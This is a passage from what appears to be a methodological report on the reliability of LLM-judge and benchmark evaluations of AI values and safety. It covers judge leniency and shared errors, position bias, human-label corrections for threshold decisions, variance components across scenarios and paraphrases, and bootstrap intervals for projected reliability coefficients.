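An evaluator can also show the judge two answers and ask which is better, or which is more cautious. Anand compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline model on 24 questions, using four judges and showing each pair of answers in both orders. The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.00 based on the 11 systems that had complete data. It stayed above 0.95 without the oldest models. Judges who disagree about whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 can still agree on which of two answers is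 better.

The drawback is that the order of the answers matters. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so putting every system in the same position doesn't remove its effect on the ranking. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results corrects for this, but requires twice as many comparisons.

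A forced choice can also produce a winner when the answers hardly differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority verdict for that pair. When the same judges scored the answers separately on a 10-point scale, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. These pairs were close by design, and verdicts on more unequal answers should be steadier.

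A small pairwise test can be imprecise even when the ceiling is high. With 30 questions and one judge, Anand's minimum detectable difference in win rate was 19.1 percentage points. The coefficient was high because the systems differed widely, with win rates from 10% to 87%.

Pairwise comparison can rank models, but it can't show whether a model meets the agency's 70% rule. A model that gives more cautious advice than the baseline 80% of the time might recommend the sure option in 90% of emergencies or in 40%, depending on the baseline. To check the rule, the agency needs each answer scored separately.

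### Lenient and strict judges

A judge that is equally lenient towards every model doesn't change their ranking, but it can change which models pass a threshold. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models score one another on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health support conversations with scores from 1 to 5. Four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order. But GPT-5.2, second in that order, averaged 4.51 with Llama 3.3 as the judge and 3.39 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a pass mark of 4, it would pass only under Llama 3.3 of these two judges.

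The choice of judge can also change the ranking. On MT-Bench, three different models came first, depending on which of the same five judges scored the answers. Qwen 2.5 ranked last on the average of all judges' scores but tied for first on its own scores. Qwen may favor its own answers, but it scored all five models between 7.87 and 8.02, so it barely distinguished between them.

Messing's study of the AILuminate safety benchmark shows how much the judge can affect the level of a score. The study collected four models' answers to 36 of the benchmark's prompts, which gave 141 usable items. Each of three judges classified every answer as safe or unsafe eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The resulting 50,760 verdicts cost about $12.

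In the November 2026 version of the paper, these sources contribute most to the variance of the mean safety score:

| Source | Share of the variance of the mean | More items reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% | no |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% | yes |
| Item × judge | 16.7% | yes |
| Wording of the instructions × judge | 12.4% | no |
| Wording of the instructions alone | under 0.5% | no |

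In single verdicts, the item-by-judge interaction was the largest source of variance, because judges agreed on most answers but disagreed about borderline ones. Averaging over 141 items shrinks this interaction, but only adding judges can reduce the variance caused by differences in their overall leniency. At least 56% of the variance would therefore remain no matter how many items Messing added. Using one judge instead of three would make the variance about two and a half times as large.

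This explains the earlier projections, in which moving from one judge and one wording to three of each cut Messing's standard error by 49%, while a far more expensive design reduced it only slightly more. The more expensive design also has three judges, and the extra money goes to wordings and repeats. Based on the published shares, a fourth judge would lower the standard error by about 10%.

The shares are rough estimates because three judges give only two degrees of freedom for estimating how much judges vary. They also apply to the models' level of safety, not to their ranking. Messing pools the four models' answers as items and includes no model-by-judge term, so the study can't show whether the judges would disagree about how the models rank.

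One version of the judge's instructions may not be enough, even though wording alone has a small effect. Rewording makes some judges stricter and others more lenient, as the wording-by-judge share of 12.4% shows. These shifts largely cancel in an average over judges, but an evaluator who uses only one judge gets the full shift.

Individual verdicts can change even more. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on five equivalent versions of various judging instructions. Agreement between repeated runs of the same instructions was 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Between versions, agreement averaged 0.69 for whether an answer followed from the evidence and only 0.26 for the overall quality of a dialogue. People given the reworded instructions reached 0.80. Judging values is probably closer to judging dialogue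 quality, the vaguer task, which is another reason to ask the judge a narrow question.

### Rotating judges across scenarios

An evaluation can use several judges without collecting more verdicts. Zhu and colleagues assign judges to answers in rotation, so that each answer gets one verdict and every judge scores an equal share. Differences in the judges' average leniency then cancel, as they would if every judge scored every answer. The method works for the same reason as spreading templates over different scenarios.

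If the agency rotates three judges over its 200 scenarios, the minimum detectable difference is 9.0 points and the absolute standard error is 4.5 points. Having all three judges score every answer would lower these to 8.6 and 4.4 points, but would require 600 verdicts per model instead of 200. The agency should shuffle the scenarios before assigning judges, and use the same judge for every model's answer to a given scenario. Otherwise, one model might get the lenient judge on the scenarios where leniency affects scores most.

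Zhu and colleagues tested the method on MT-Bench with five verdicts per question, treating the full panel's ranking as correct. A single judge put the wrong model first in 51% of simulated evaluations. Having all five judges score the same answer to each question reduced this to 27%, and rotation reduced it to 20%, because each judge then scored a different answer.

### Errors that judges share

Averaging scores across judges removes only the differences between judges. If every judge scores cautious advice five points too high, their average is also five points too high, and adding another judge from the same population won't correct this error.

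In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often judges make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families labelled how the two sentences in a pair relate, using pairs that had each been labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By Kish's formula, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)), and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the majority vote.

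Recent models from different companies can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with a known preferred answer. On 400 general pairs, each judge was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

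Smaller open-weight models made different mistakes from the frontier models, so adding five of them to a panel of six frontier models roughly doubled the panel's effective size on the general pairs. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of those pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. On the safety pairs, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Adding weak judges can therefore make a panel's errors more independent and still lower its accuracy, so an evaluator should check a mixed panel against human labels before using it.

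These findings are compatible with Anand's result that averaging judges works as the formula predicts. Anand's component describes only how judges differ from one another, and averaging reduces those differences. Kohli, and Hossain and colleagues, compare judges with an outside standard, which also reveals the errors the judges share.

A decision study can't separate errors that all the judges share from the quantity it is meant to measure. If all the judges misread one answer, the mistake looks like variation between answers, and its effect shrinks as the evaluator adds scenarios. If they all prefer one model's style, the preference becomes part of σ²(m) and raises the coefficient. A preference for longer answers is a likely example. Length explained 13 to 17% of the variance between systems in Anand's public question sets, although some longer answers may have been better.

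*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) shows how this affects a threshold. Three judge models from different companies scored role-played political decisions from −100 (right) to 100 (left). They agreed closely, with chance-corrected agreement between 0.84 and 0.91. Yet their scores for a control answer written to be balanced averaged 15.5, with a standard deviation of only 1.6. Seven of the eight models tested scored between 25 and 39.

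If the control answer was balanced, a large part of the models' apparent left lean could come from the judges. If the judges shifted every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but a test of whether a model is neutral would have the wrong zero point. One control answer is weak evidence for the size of the shift, since it may lean slightly. An evaluator could write several control answers for each topic and have people with different politics check them.

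Rescoring the answers with another judge can help check a ranking. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, used Claude Opus 4.5 as its main judge and tested no other Anthropic models, so the judge never scored models from its own family. A second judge, GLM-4.7, gave consistent rankings. But two judges can agree because they share a bias, so the study also compared the main judge with human annotators and tested the effect of hiding the countries' names. Hiding the names changed the scores only slightly.

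### Correcting a threshold score with human labels

Deciding whether a score meets a threshold requires an estimate of the judge's error relative to human ratings, which adding more judges cannot provide. The errors often run in one direction. In Zhu's study of science answers, the judge marked 10.4% of missing points as present but only 0.1% of present points as missing, so too many answers passed.

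Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for such errors with a sample of answers that people have also labelled. Let p̂ be the share of answers that the judge counts as recommending the sure option. Let q₁ be the share of real recommendations that the judge recognises, and q₀ the share of other answers that it correctly rejects. The corrected rate is

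θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge marks 76% of a model's 200 answers as recommending the sure option. People label another 200 answers, and the judge agrees with them on 95% of the 100 that recommend it and 80% of the 100 that don't. The corrected rate is (0.76 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or 74.7%.

The correction also widens the interval, because the error rates are estimates and dividing by 0.75 magnifies the sampling error. Under Lee and colleagues' formula, the standard error rises from 3.0 to 4.8 points, and the one-sided 95% lower bound falls from 71.1% to 66.8%. The model therefore fails the 70% rule, which it passed on the judge's uncorrected verdicts. Unlimited human labels would raise the bound only to 68%, so the agency would need more scenarios as well.

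The correction still works if sure recommendations are more common in the labelled sample than in the evaluation, but the judge's two error rates have to be the same in both. The rates may differ when the labelled answers come from another model. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* notes that judges tend to favour answers from their own model family and can prefer longer ones. It recommends a regression that estimates the grader's effect together with the models' scores. For a decision about one model, the simplest safeguard is to have people label that model's answers.

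## Which sources of variation dominate in published studies of values and safety

An evaluator who can't run a pilot, or has to decide how large to make one, needs a starting guess about the variance components. Published studies of values and safety contain useful numbers, but most are ratios of standard deviations, coefficients of variation or rates of changed verdicts rather than variance components. They also describe averages over very different numbers of observations, so the evaluator has to convert them before comparing them.

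### Noise compared with the differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad gave 12 models ten questions from the surveys behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries by their cultural values. Each model answered every question under 30 system prompts, made from three tones and ten descriptions of the respondent. It then answered ten more times under one of those prompts with different random seeds. For each model and question, the researchers calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

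[σ(seed) + σ(prompt)] / σ(culture)

The first two terms are the standard deviations of the model's answers across seeds and across prompts. The third is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. The ratio had a median of 0.87 and exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 model–question pairs for which it could be calculated.

The variances of two independent noise sources add, so their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squared standard deviations. Nguyen and Ahmad add the standard deviations instead, as a deliberate upper bound on the noise. This makes a finding that a pair is reliable more cautious, but it also makes more pairs look unreliable. With σ(seed) = 0.6, σ(prompt) = 0.8 and σ(culture) = 1.2, the ratio of combined noise to σ(culture) is 1.17 by their method and 0.83 by the square-root method. Their sum overstates the combined noise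 by at most 41%, so the 14 pairs with a ratio above 2 would count as unreliable either way.

The ratio also describes only one answer under one prompt. Averaging over several independent prompts divides the noise by the square root of their number, so ten prompts would reduce the 0.83 in the example to 0.26. A ratio of N corresponds to a coefficient of 1/(1 + N²), which for the median pair is 0.57 with one prompt and 0.84 with four. The worst pair, with a ratio of 5.56, would need 31 prompts just to reach a ratio of 1. The finding that noise exceeds signal in 42% of pairs is therefore a reason to use several prompts, and a handful would be enough for most pairs.

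Two features of the design complicate this projection. The 30 prompts share three tones, so averaging over all of them divides the effect of tone by only three. Part of the effect of tone is also common to all models. The combative tone moved the average model by 0.51 units on the map's vertical axis. A common shift doesn't change how models rank but still increases σ(prompt), so the ratio overstates the noise for an evaluator who only wants to rank models.

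Nguyen and Ahmad recommend excluding items with a ratio above 1 from any claim about a model's culture, which would remove a median of four of the ten items per model. But the remaining items would differ between models, so differences between items would no longer cancel. Averaging over more prompts avoids this problem. Rewording an item can also help. The median ratio for one question was 1.45 when they asked about "the role of God" and 0.95 when they used the survey's own wording. Making up for that difference would take 2.3 times as many prompts.

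The study can't fully separate sampling noise from the effect of wording. Each prompt received one answer, and the researchers ran API models at their providers' default temperatures, so for some models σ(prompt) already contains sampling noise and the sum counts it twice. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sum instead undercounts sampling noise, because the researchers ran it at deterministic settings, which make σ(seed) zero. The ratios also apply only to these ten questions and don't show how much a model's position would change with ten others.

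### When the ranking depends on the benchmark

*Safety Under Scaffolding* is the closest of these studies to a full decision study. Its October 2026 version covers 60,112 scored answers from six models. Each model answered benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy, both directly and through three scaffolds. One model lacks usable sycophancy results, so the generalizability analysis uses the other five. The coefficient of 0.25 mentioned earlier is low mainly because the model-by-benchmark interaction accounts for 59% of the variance.

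A second table in the paper attributes only 1.9% of the variance to that interaction, 15.1% to benchmarks and 77.6% to the residual. The interaction's share is smaller there because the table describes single answers, whereas the 59% describes averages over several hundred answers, which removes most of the residual. The 59% must also leave out differences in difficulty that all models share, since these are about eight times as large as the interaction. An evaluator who planned from the 77.6% would collect more answers per benchmark and barely improve the ranking.

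The paper's projection to 0.51 increases the scaffolds and the benchmarks together. Working backwards from the published figures gives approximate components of 0.0007 for models, 0.0004 for model by scaffold, 0.007 for model by benchmark and 0.004 for the three-way interaction. With these, an evaluator can project the two changes separately:

| Design | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 4 scaffolds, 4 benchmarks | 0.25 |
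| 8 scaffolds, 4 benchmarks | 0.27 |
| 4 scaffolds, 12 benchmarks | 0.48 |
| 8 scaffolds, 12 benchmarks | 0.51 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the extra benchmarks. However, the four benchmarks measure different properties, and a model can be both truthful and sycophantic. If the evaluator treats the four as fixed, the interaction counts as signal and the same components give a coefficient of about 0.88. The low coefficient therefore means that an average over four benchmarks is a poor guide to how the models would rank on four others, not that the individual benchmark scores are imprecise. A safety team would learn more from four separate scores.

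These figures are a rough guide. The coefficient rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and falls to zero when the excluded data are restored, and five models are too few to give a narrow interval, as the next section explains. The analysis also can't separate variation between items from variation between repeated samples, because each cell averages over both, and the researchers didn't paraphrase the items.

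*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* shows the same pattern between scenarios. It scored nine models from 0 to 1 on how coherently they handled three dilemmas. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on a chemical spill and 0.21 on a customer's question about data policy. Applying the hand method from the pilot section to the published scores gives a mean square of 0.014 for models and 0.039 for the interaction between model and scenario. The estimated variance between models is therefore negative, and the study's 10,500 answers per model provide no evidence that any model is more coherent than the others in general.

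Models sometimes differ too little to rank usefully. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, ten models chose among actions that expressed different values, and the value profiles of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher. When models are this similar, a minimum detectable difference is a better target than a reliability coefficient.

### Averages that hide unsteady answers

*Knowing But Not Doing* also reports the comparison cited earlier, in which five wordings changed results by 9.3% of the mean on a values questionnaire and by 2.5% for decisions in scenarios. The two means differ greatly in size, so these percentages don't show that scenario decisions are about four times steadier.

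The questionnaire has 40 items for ten values, or about four per value. The scenario test has 15,000 questions with four options each, and each value is an option in about 6,000 of them. Suppose a model picks a value a quarter of the time it is offered, and draws every answer afresh at random under each wording. Its selection rate would still vary between wordings by only

√(0.25 × 0.75/6,000)/0.25 = 2.2%

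The observed 2.5% is therefore equally compatible with very unsteady individual answers and with steady answers plus a small shift that affects all questions under one wording. The published percentages can't distinguish the two. The two cases would call for different designs, because more scenarios would reduce the first kind of error but not the second.

Part of the 9.3% isn't due to wording in the strict sense, because the versions of the questionnaire also differ in their answer labels or task. One asks how much a description is "like me", while another asks how well it is "aligned with my approach". A third tells the model to respond as if it were an individual reflecting on its internal state.

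The percentages are still useful to an evaluator who plans to use the same instruments. Averaging over five wordings would reduce them to about 4.2% and 1.1% if the wordings are independent. The percentages can't help the evaluator choose the number of samples, because the main runs used the lowest available temperature. A check at two higher temperatures with four of the models found no significant change in how often the models chose each value, but it too compared averages.

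### Rewording, retelling and adding content

van Nuenen and Sachdeva used their 2,939 everyday dilemmas to produce nearly 30,000 altered versions. Four models judged who was at fault, and the researchers counted how often a verdict differed from the model's usual verdict on the original. They also varied the instructions on a smaller sample.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits to details | 7.5% |
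| Added remarks that bear on blame | 10.8% |
| Retelling in a neutral first person | 21.3% |
| Retelling in the third person | 27.3% |
| Same text, explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| Same text, instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Same text, no instruction to give a verdict | 55.0% |

Only some of these rates belong in a wording component. The added remarks include admissions such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", which are evidence about the narrator, so a changed verdict may be correct. The retellings preserve the conflict but drop the forum's vocabulary and come with their own judging instructions, so the design can't isolate the effect of viewpoint. The last three rows change the template and keep the dilemma the same.

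Small edits probably have a real but modest effect on the steadier models. The pooled rate of changed verdicts, 7.5%, is below the average noise level of 8.3%, but for GPT-4.1 the edits changed 7.3% of verdicts against a noise level of 3.9%. The noise level also overstates how often a single new run would differ from the majority, because it counts every dilemma on which three identical runs weren't unanimous, and usually only one of the three disagrees.

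An evaluator can convert a rate like this into a variance. If answers are scored 0 or 1 and two answers to the same scenario differ in a share f of cases, the variance within scenarios is f/2. Across all content changes, 12.4% of verdicts changed, and 58% of those changes moved the narrator from blamed to cleared or the reverse. For a score that records only whether the narrator is blamed, f is therefore about 0.07 and the variance about 0.036. The total variance of such a score can be as high as 0.25, so differences between dilemmas probably account for most of it. This estimate is rough because the researchers compared each new verdict with the majority of three runs.

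Verdicts on contested dilemmas are much less stable. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed only the other party. People who write value evaluations usually look for dilemmas with two defensible answers, so they should expect variation closer to 54%.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tested dilemmas of this kind and found that paraphrasing alone could change how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points. This is the largest change in 135 comparisons (nine models, three scenarios and five levels of severity), so it isn't typical. The published stability scores convert to standard deviations between paraphrases of about 13 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a sales scenario and 22 points for Llama 3.3 in the data-policy scenario.

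In an evaluation with one scenario, a 22-point error from wording would make the result nearly useless, and sampling the same wording 100 times wouldn't reduce it. With 200 scenarios that each have their own wording, the same variation contributes only 22/√200, or about 1.6 points, to the standard error. Large paraphrase effects are therefore mainly a problem for evaluations with few scenarios.

### How much repeated samples contribute

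*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) varied dilemmas, question forms and repeats together. Ten models in 23 configurations rated the two courses of action in each of 20 moral dilemmas, under 24 combinations of rating scale, direction, wording and course. The models ran at temperature 1, and the main analysis uses 18 of the dilemmas. In the median configuration, repeats accounted for 9.8% of the variance between forms, and the forms themselves accounted for the rest. The share due to repeats was no more than 28% in any configuration.

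These shares describe forms that Huang asked four or five times each. For a single rating, sampling would make up about a third of the variance within a dilemma. One randomly chosen form preserved the order of the dilemmas with a coefficient between 0.79 and 0.97, so the variance between dilemmas was roughly 4 to 32 times the variance between forms. An evaluator who wants a model's average position should therefore add dilemmas first. The object of measurement here is the dilemma, so these high coefficients don't mean that the test can rank models.

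Models also differ widely in how much they vary between samples. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models each of the 30 items in a moral questionnaire ten times under each of 100 personas. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average standard deviation between repeats was about 0.01 for the steadiest model and 0.3 for the least steady ones. The standard deviation across personas was between 0.66 and 1.04 for every model. Sampling therefore accounted for at most about a sixth of the combined variance from sampling and personas.

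Costa and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, so their results give a low estimate of the variation due to sampling. Their estimate of the variation due to wording is high, because a persona changes who is supposed to be answering as well as the wording of the prompt. The results are most relevant to a developer whose operators assign characters to the model, and they suggest testing many characters a few times each.

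Sampling can be the largest source of variance in a single answer when the model has no clear preference. On the data-policy scenario, six of the nine models in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* took the action close to half the time. For Llama 3.3, the variance within that scenario was about 0.21, of which roughly 0.16 came from sampling and 0.05 from paraphrases. Averaging ten samples of one wording reduces the sampling part to 0.016 but leaves the paraphrase part at 0.05, so even in this scenario an evaluator would soon gain more from a new wording than from another sample.

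Capability benchmarks aren't a safe substitute for this evidence. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that changes to the prompt accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly, but many of those changes were typos, extra spaces or padding. Paraphrases had much less effect, lowering Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 0.4 points on average, compared with 6.5 for word-level errors. The study also ran each prompt only once, so the share of variance it attributes to prompt changes includes sampling noise.

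### How far answer format explains the differences

The studies ask for answers in different formats, including ratings, forced choices, actions and free advice. Changing the format can shift a score by more than paraphrasing usually does. *Safety Under Scaffolding* compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items, and the open-ended answers scored 4.8 points higher on bias and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy. But a judge model scored the open-ended answers, while a script scored the multiple-choice ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring.

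van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a larger shift when they removed the instruction to give a verdict. The share of answers that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of responses to the original dilemmas gave no verdict at all. A model had to sort the free advice into verdicts, and two people who did the same task agreed only moderately. Some of the 55% of changed verdicts must therefore come from the sorting.

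Huang's results separate the effect of question format from the effect of scoring more cleanly. The spread between equivalent rating forms was 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. In yes/no questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed a course of action about 91 percentage points less often when "yes" stood for it than when "no" did. About a fifth of that model's yes/no responses were unreadable, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 74 points. When models stated their decisions in free text, two judge models agreed on 99.3% of the decisions, and the resulting positions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings.

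Format therefore explains much of the disagreement between studies about the level of a model's values, but less of the disagreement about which source of variation is largest. Wording mattered a great deal in both Nguyen and Ahmad's ratings and the actions in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, although the two formats have little in common. The difference between 9.3% and 2.5% in *Knowing But Not Doing* could come entirely from how many questions went into each average.

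An evaluator can cancel a model's preference for the word "yes" by asking each yes/no question in both directions and averaging the results. This doesn't remove every format effect. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no preference for the word itself, but with neutral labels such as A and B it still favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42.

### Comparing the sources

The largest source of variation depends on the decision as well as on the study.

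| Study | Level of one model's score | Ranking of models | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Ahmad | wording, for a fixed set of ten questions | not separated from level | usually smaller than wording |
| *Safety Under Scaffolding* | benchmark | model × benchmark | merged with items |
| *Knowing But Not Doing* | unclear, because only averages are available | very little to rank | not estimated |
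| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | dilemma, then template and viewpoint | not estimated | 4 to 13% of dilemmas without a unanimous verdict |
| *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* | paraphrase, within a scenario | model × scenario | large in single answers, small after 100 |
| Huang | dilemma, then question form | not estimated | about a third of the variance within a dilemma |

Scenarios or benchmarks are the largest source of variation in every study that sampled enough of them to compare with wording. Wording is the largest source mainly when the questions are fixed or there are very few scenarios. None of the studies supports using most of an evaluation budget on repeated samples. When a judge scores the answers, the judge can add more variation than all of these, as it did in Messing's analysis of the AILuminate safety benchmark.

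No published decision study appears to cross scenarios, paraphrases and repeated samples for a measure of values. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* varies all three, but it has only three scenarios and doesn't project how reliable the results would be with different numbers of each. Huang varies dilemmas, forms and repeats, but also makes no such projections and doesn't treat the model as the object of measurement. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* does make projections, but over different instruments instead of paraphrases.

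Comparable studies exist for other subjects. For example, *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses a decision study to choose how many repeats and models to include in an audit of brand recommendations. Anand notes that earlier applications of generalizability theory to language models treated the item as the object of measurement, so they assessed the quality of annotations rather than how well a benchmark separates systems.

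A value study wouldn't need more data than researchers already collect. The 10,500 answers per model in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* would be enough for 1,050 scenarios with five paraphrases each and two samples per paraphrase. Writing that many good scenarios would be the hard part.

### A starting guess without a pilot

When answers are scored 0 or 1, an evaluator can avoid most of the guessing about the relative sizes of the error components by giving every scenario its own wording and collecting one answer to each, because only the components' total then matters. For a model that averages 80%, that total is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so with 400 scenarios the absolute standard error is √(0.16/400), or 2.0 points. If two models answer the same 400 prompts, the minimum detectable difference is at most about 5.5 points.

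In other designs, the standard error does depend on the guess. Suppose an evaluator asks each of 80 scenarios in five wordings. The standard error is 4.0 points if scenarios account for 0.12 of the 0.16, but 3.0 points if they account for only 0.05. Huang's results suggest planning for the larger figure until a pilot shows otherwise.

The calculation leaves out the effect of any template that all the scenarios share. Data from van Nuenen and Sachdeva give a rough estimate of that effect. Under their three structured sets of instructions, models blamed exactly one party in 67.2%, 71.0% and 78.8% of cases, a standard deviation of 5.9 points. If the claim has to hold across such instructions, a single template would add almost three times as much error as the 400 scenarios. Four templates, each used for a quarter of the scenarios, would add about 3 points, which is still more than the scenarios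 add.

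## How far to trust the projection and how to check it

A pilot replaces guesses about the variance components with estimates, but the estimates can be far off, and the evaluation may differ from the pilot in ways that affect the projection. Even an accurate projection describes only how repeatable the scores are, not whether they predict what a model does in use.

### Coefficients from a few models

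The variance between models, σ²(m), is the least certain number in most projections. Even if an evaluator knew the universe scores of n models exactly, the variance of those scores would still be only an estimate, because another n models would have a different spread. If the scores are roughly normal, the estimate's relative standard error is √(2/(n − 1)), or 71% for five models, and adding scenarios cannot reduce it.

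Error in the scores adds to this uncertainty. The variance of the observed averages is an estimate of σ²(m) + σ²(δ), and the evaluator subtracts σ²(δ) to get σ²(m). The subtraction makes the estimate smaller without reducing its standard error, so the relative standard error is at least √(2/(n − 1)) divided by the generalizability coefficient. For five models and a coefficient of 0.5, that is 141%.

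The table assumes that the evaluator knows the relative error precisely, so real intervals are somewhat wider.

| Models in the pilot | Smallest relative standard error of σ²(m) | 95% interval for an estimated coefficient of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 0.44 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.58 to 0.94 |
| 20 | 32% | 0.65 to 0.91 |
| 42 | 22% | 0.70 to 0.88 |

With five models, an estimate of 0.80 could come from an evaluation that ranks models poorly or from one that ranks them almost perfectly. The interval from 0 to 0.88 in *Safety Under Scaffolding* also came from five models.

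Relative error is much easier to estimate than σ²(m). With six models, 200 shared scenarios and one fixed template, the estimate of σ²(δ) has 5 × 199 = 995 degrees of freedom and a relative standard error of 4.5%, compared with at least 63% for σ²(m). Evaluators should therefore publish σ²(δ) and σ²(Δ) next to any coefficient. Readers can then calculate a standard error or a minimum detectable difference without σ²(m), and work out the coefficient for their own group of models.

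### Bootstrap and posterior intervals

With several facets, there is no simple formula for the interval. The usual substitute is a parametric bootstrap, which *Estimating ratio of variance components in a balanced one-way random effect model* (2026) sets out for the ratio of two components. For a decision study, the steps are:

1. Estimate the variance components from the pilot.
2. Draw new model, scenario and template effects, their interactions and the residuals from normal distributions with those variances, and add them up to make a simulated pilot of the same size.
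3. Estimate the components from the simulated pilot and calculate the projected coefficient and standard error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

Resampling the real models instead works badly when there are few of them. Five draws with replacement from five models contain only 3.4 different models on average, and the duplicates make the models look more alike than they are.

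The percentiles in step 4 are also inaccurate when there are few models. For six models and an estimated coefficient of 0.80, they give an interval of about 0 to 0.92, while the exact calculation gives 0.49 to 0.97. The bootstrap-t method, which divides each simulated error by its own standard error, corrects most of this discrepancy. Evaluators can test any method by simulating pilots with known components and counting how often the interval contains the true value. *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725* (2026) compares three bootstrap procedures this way, under 64 combinations of sample size and variance ratio.

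A variance component that is estimated at zero in the pilot needs particular care, because pilots simulated from that estimate will contain no such effect and the interval will be too narrow. In a study of political ratings with 150 items, Messing estimated the prompt variance at 0.000, with an upper limit of 0.018. The item variance was 0.880, which contributes 0.880/150 = 0.006 to the variance of the average. With a single prompt, a prompt variance at the upper limit would contribute 0.018, three times as much as the items.

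The Bayesian fit described earlier avoids the false zero, and the middle 95% of its projected coefficients form a posterior interval. With only five or six models, this interval depends heavily on the prior for the spread between models, so the evaluator should report it under two priors. Reporting the share of projected coefficients that meet the target also helps, because readers are less likely to misread "a 40% chance of reaching 0.8" than "0.79".

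### Models that are too alike

The developer's plan of 80 scenarios under five templates had a projected generalizability coefficient of 0.92, based on pilot models whose scores had a standard deviation of 10 points. If the final candidates are versions of one model and their scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the coefficient falls to 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.00082) = 0.52, but the minimum detectable difference stays at 7.9 points.

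A pilot that mixes old and new models makes the projected coefficient too high for an evaluation comparing similar models. A pilot of nearly identical models makes the coefficient too low, so a good evaluation looks useless. Evaluators can recalculate the coefficient with the spread among models they expect in the main evaluation, or plan with the minimum detectable difference instead.

### Paraphrases from one writer

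A pilot can underestimate the wording variance if a single language model writes all the paraphrases. The consequences depend on what the paraphrases have in common.

If the rewriting model's formal tone made an AI four points more cautious in every scenario than callers' own words would, the pilot couldn't detect it, because a constant shift adds no variance. With 400 scenarios, the score would be four points too high, but the reported standard error would be only about two points.

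If every rewrite of the outbreak scenario keeps the phrase "for certain", and rewrites of other scenarios keep other loaded phrases, the effects of these phrases differ between scenarios and become part of the scenario component. The standard error stays correct, but the evaluator underestimates how much it would help to use more varied paraphrases.

To measure the effect of the writer, an evaluator can have two or three models and a few people each rewrite every scenario in the pilot. This makes the writer a facet crossed with scenarios, with its own variance component. Messing took a smaller precaution by including the original benchmark wording among the five variants.

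People's answers can also show whether a paraphrase kept its meaning. For *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 rephrase the items of three questionnaires, had two researchers adjust the rephrased items, and collected answers to both versions from 150 people in the United States. If people answer the two versions differently, the rewording has probably changed the question, and a model that also answers them differently isn't being inconsistent.

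### Error that differs between models or scenarios

A pooled standard error can lead to the wrong verdict on the model nearest the threshold. Suppose six models each answer 200 scenarios once. Five choose the sure option 95% of the time, and the sixth chooses it 74% of the time. The variance of single answers is 0.0475 for each of the first five and 0.192 for the sixth. The pooled standard error is 1.9 points, which gives the sixth model a lower bound of 70.9%, so it passes the agency's 70% rule. Its own standard error is 3.1 points, which lowers the bound to 68.9%, so it fails.

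Answers scored 0 or 1 vary most when a model's average is near 50%, so pooling such a model with models that average close to 100% understates its error. Calculating each model's standard error from its own answers avoids this.

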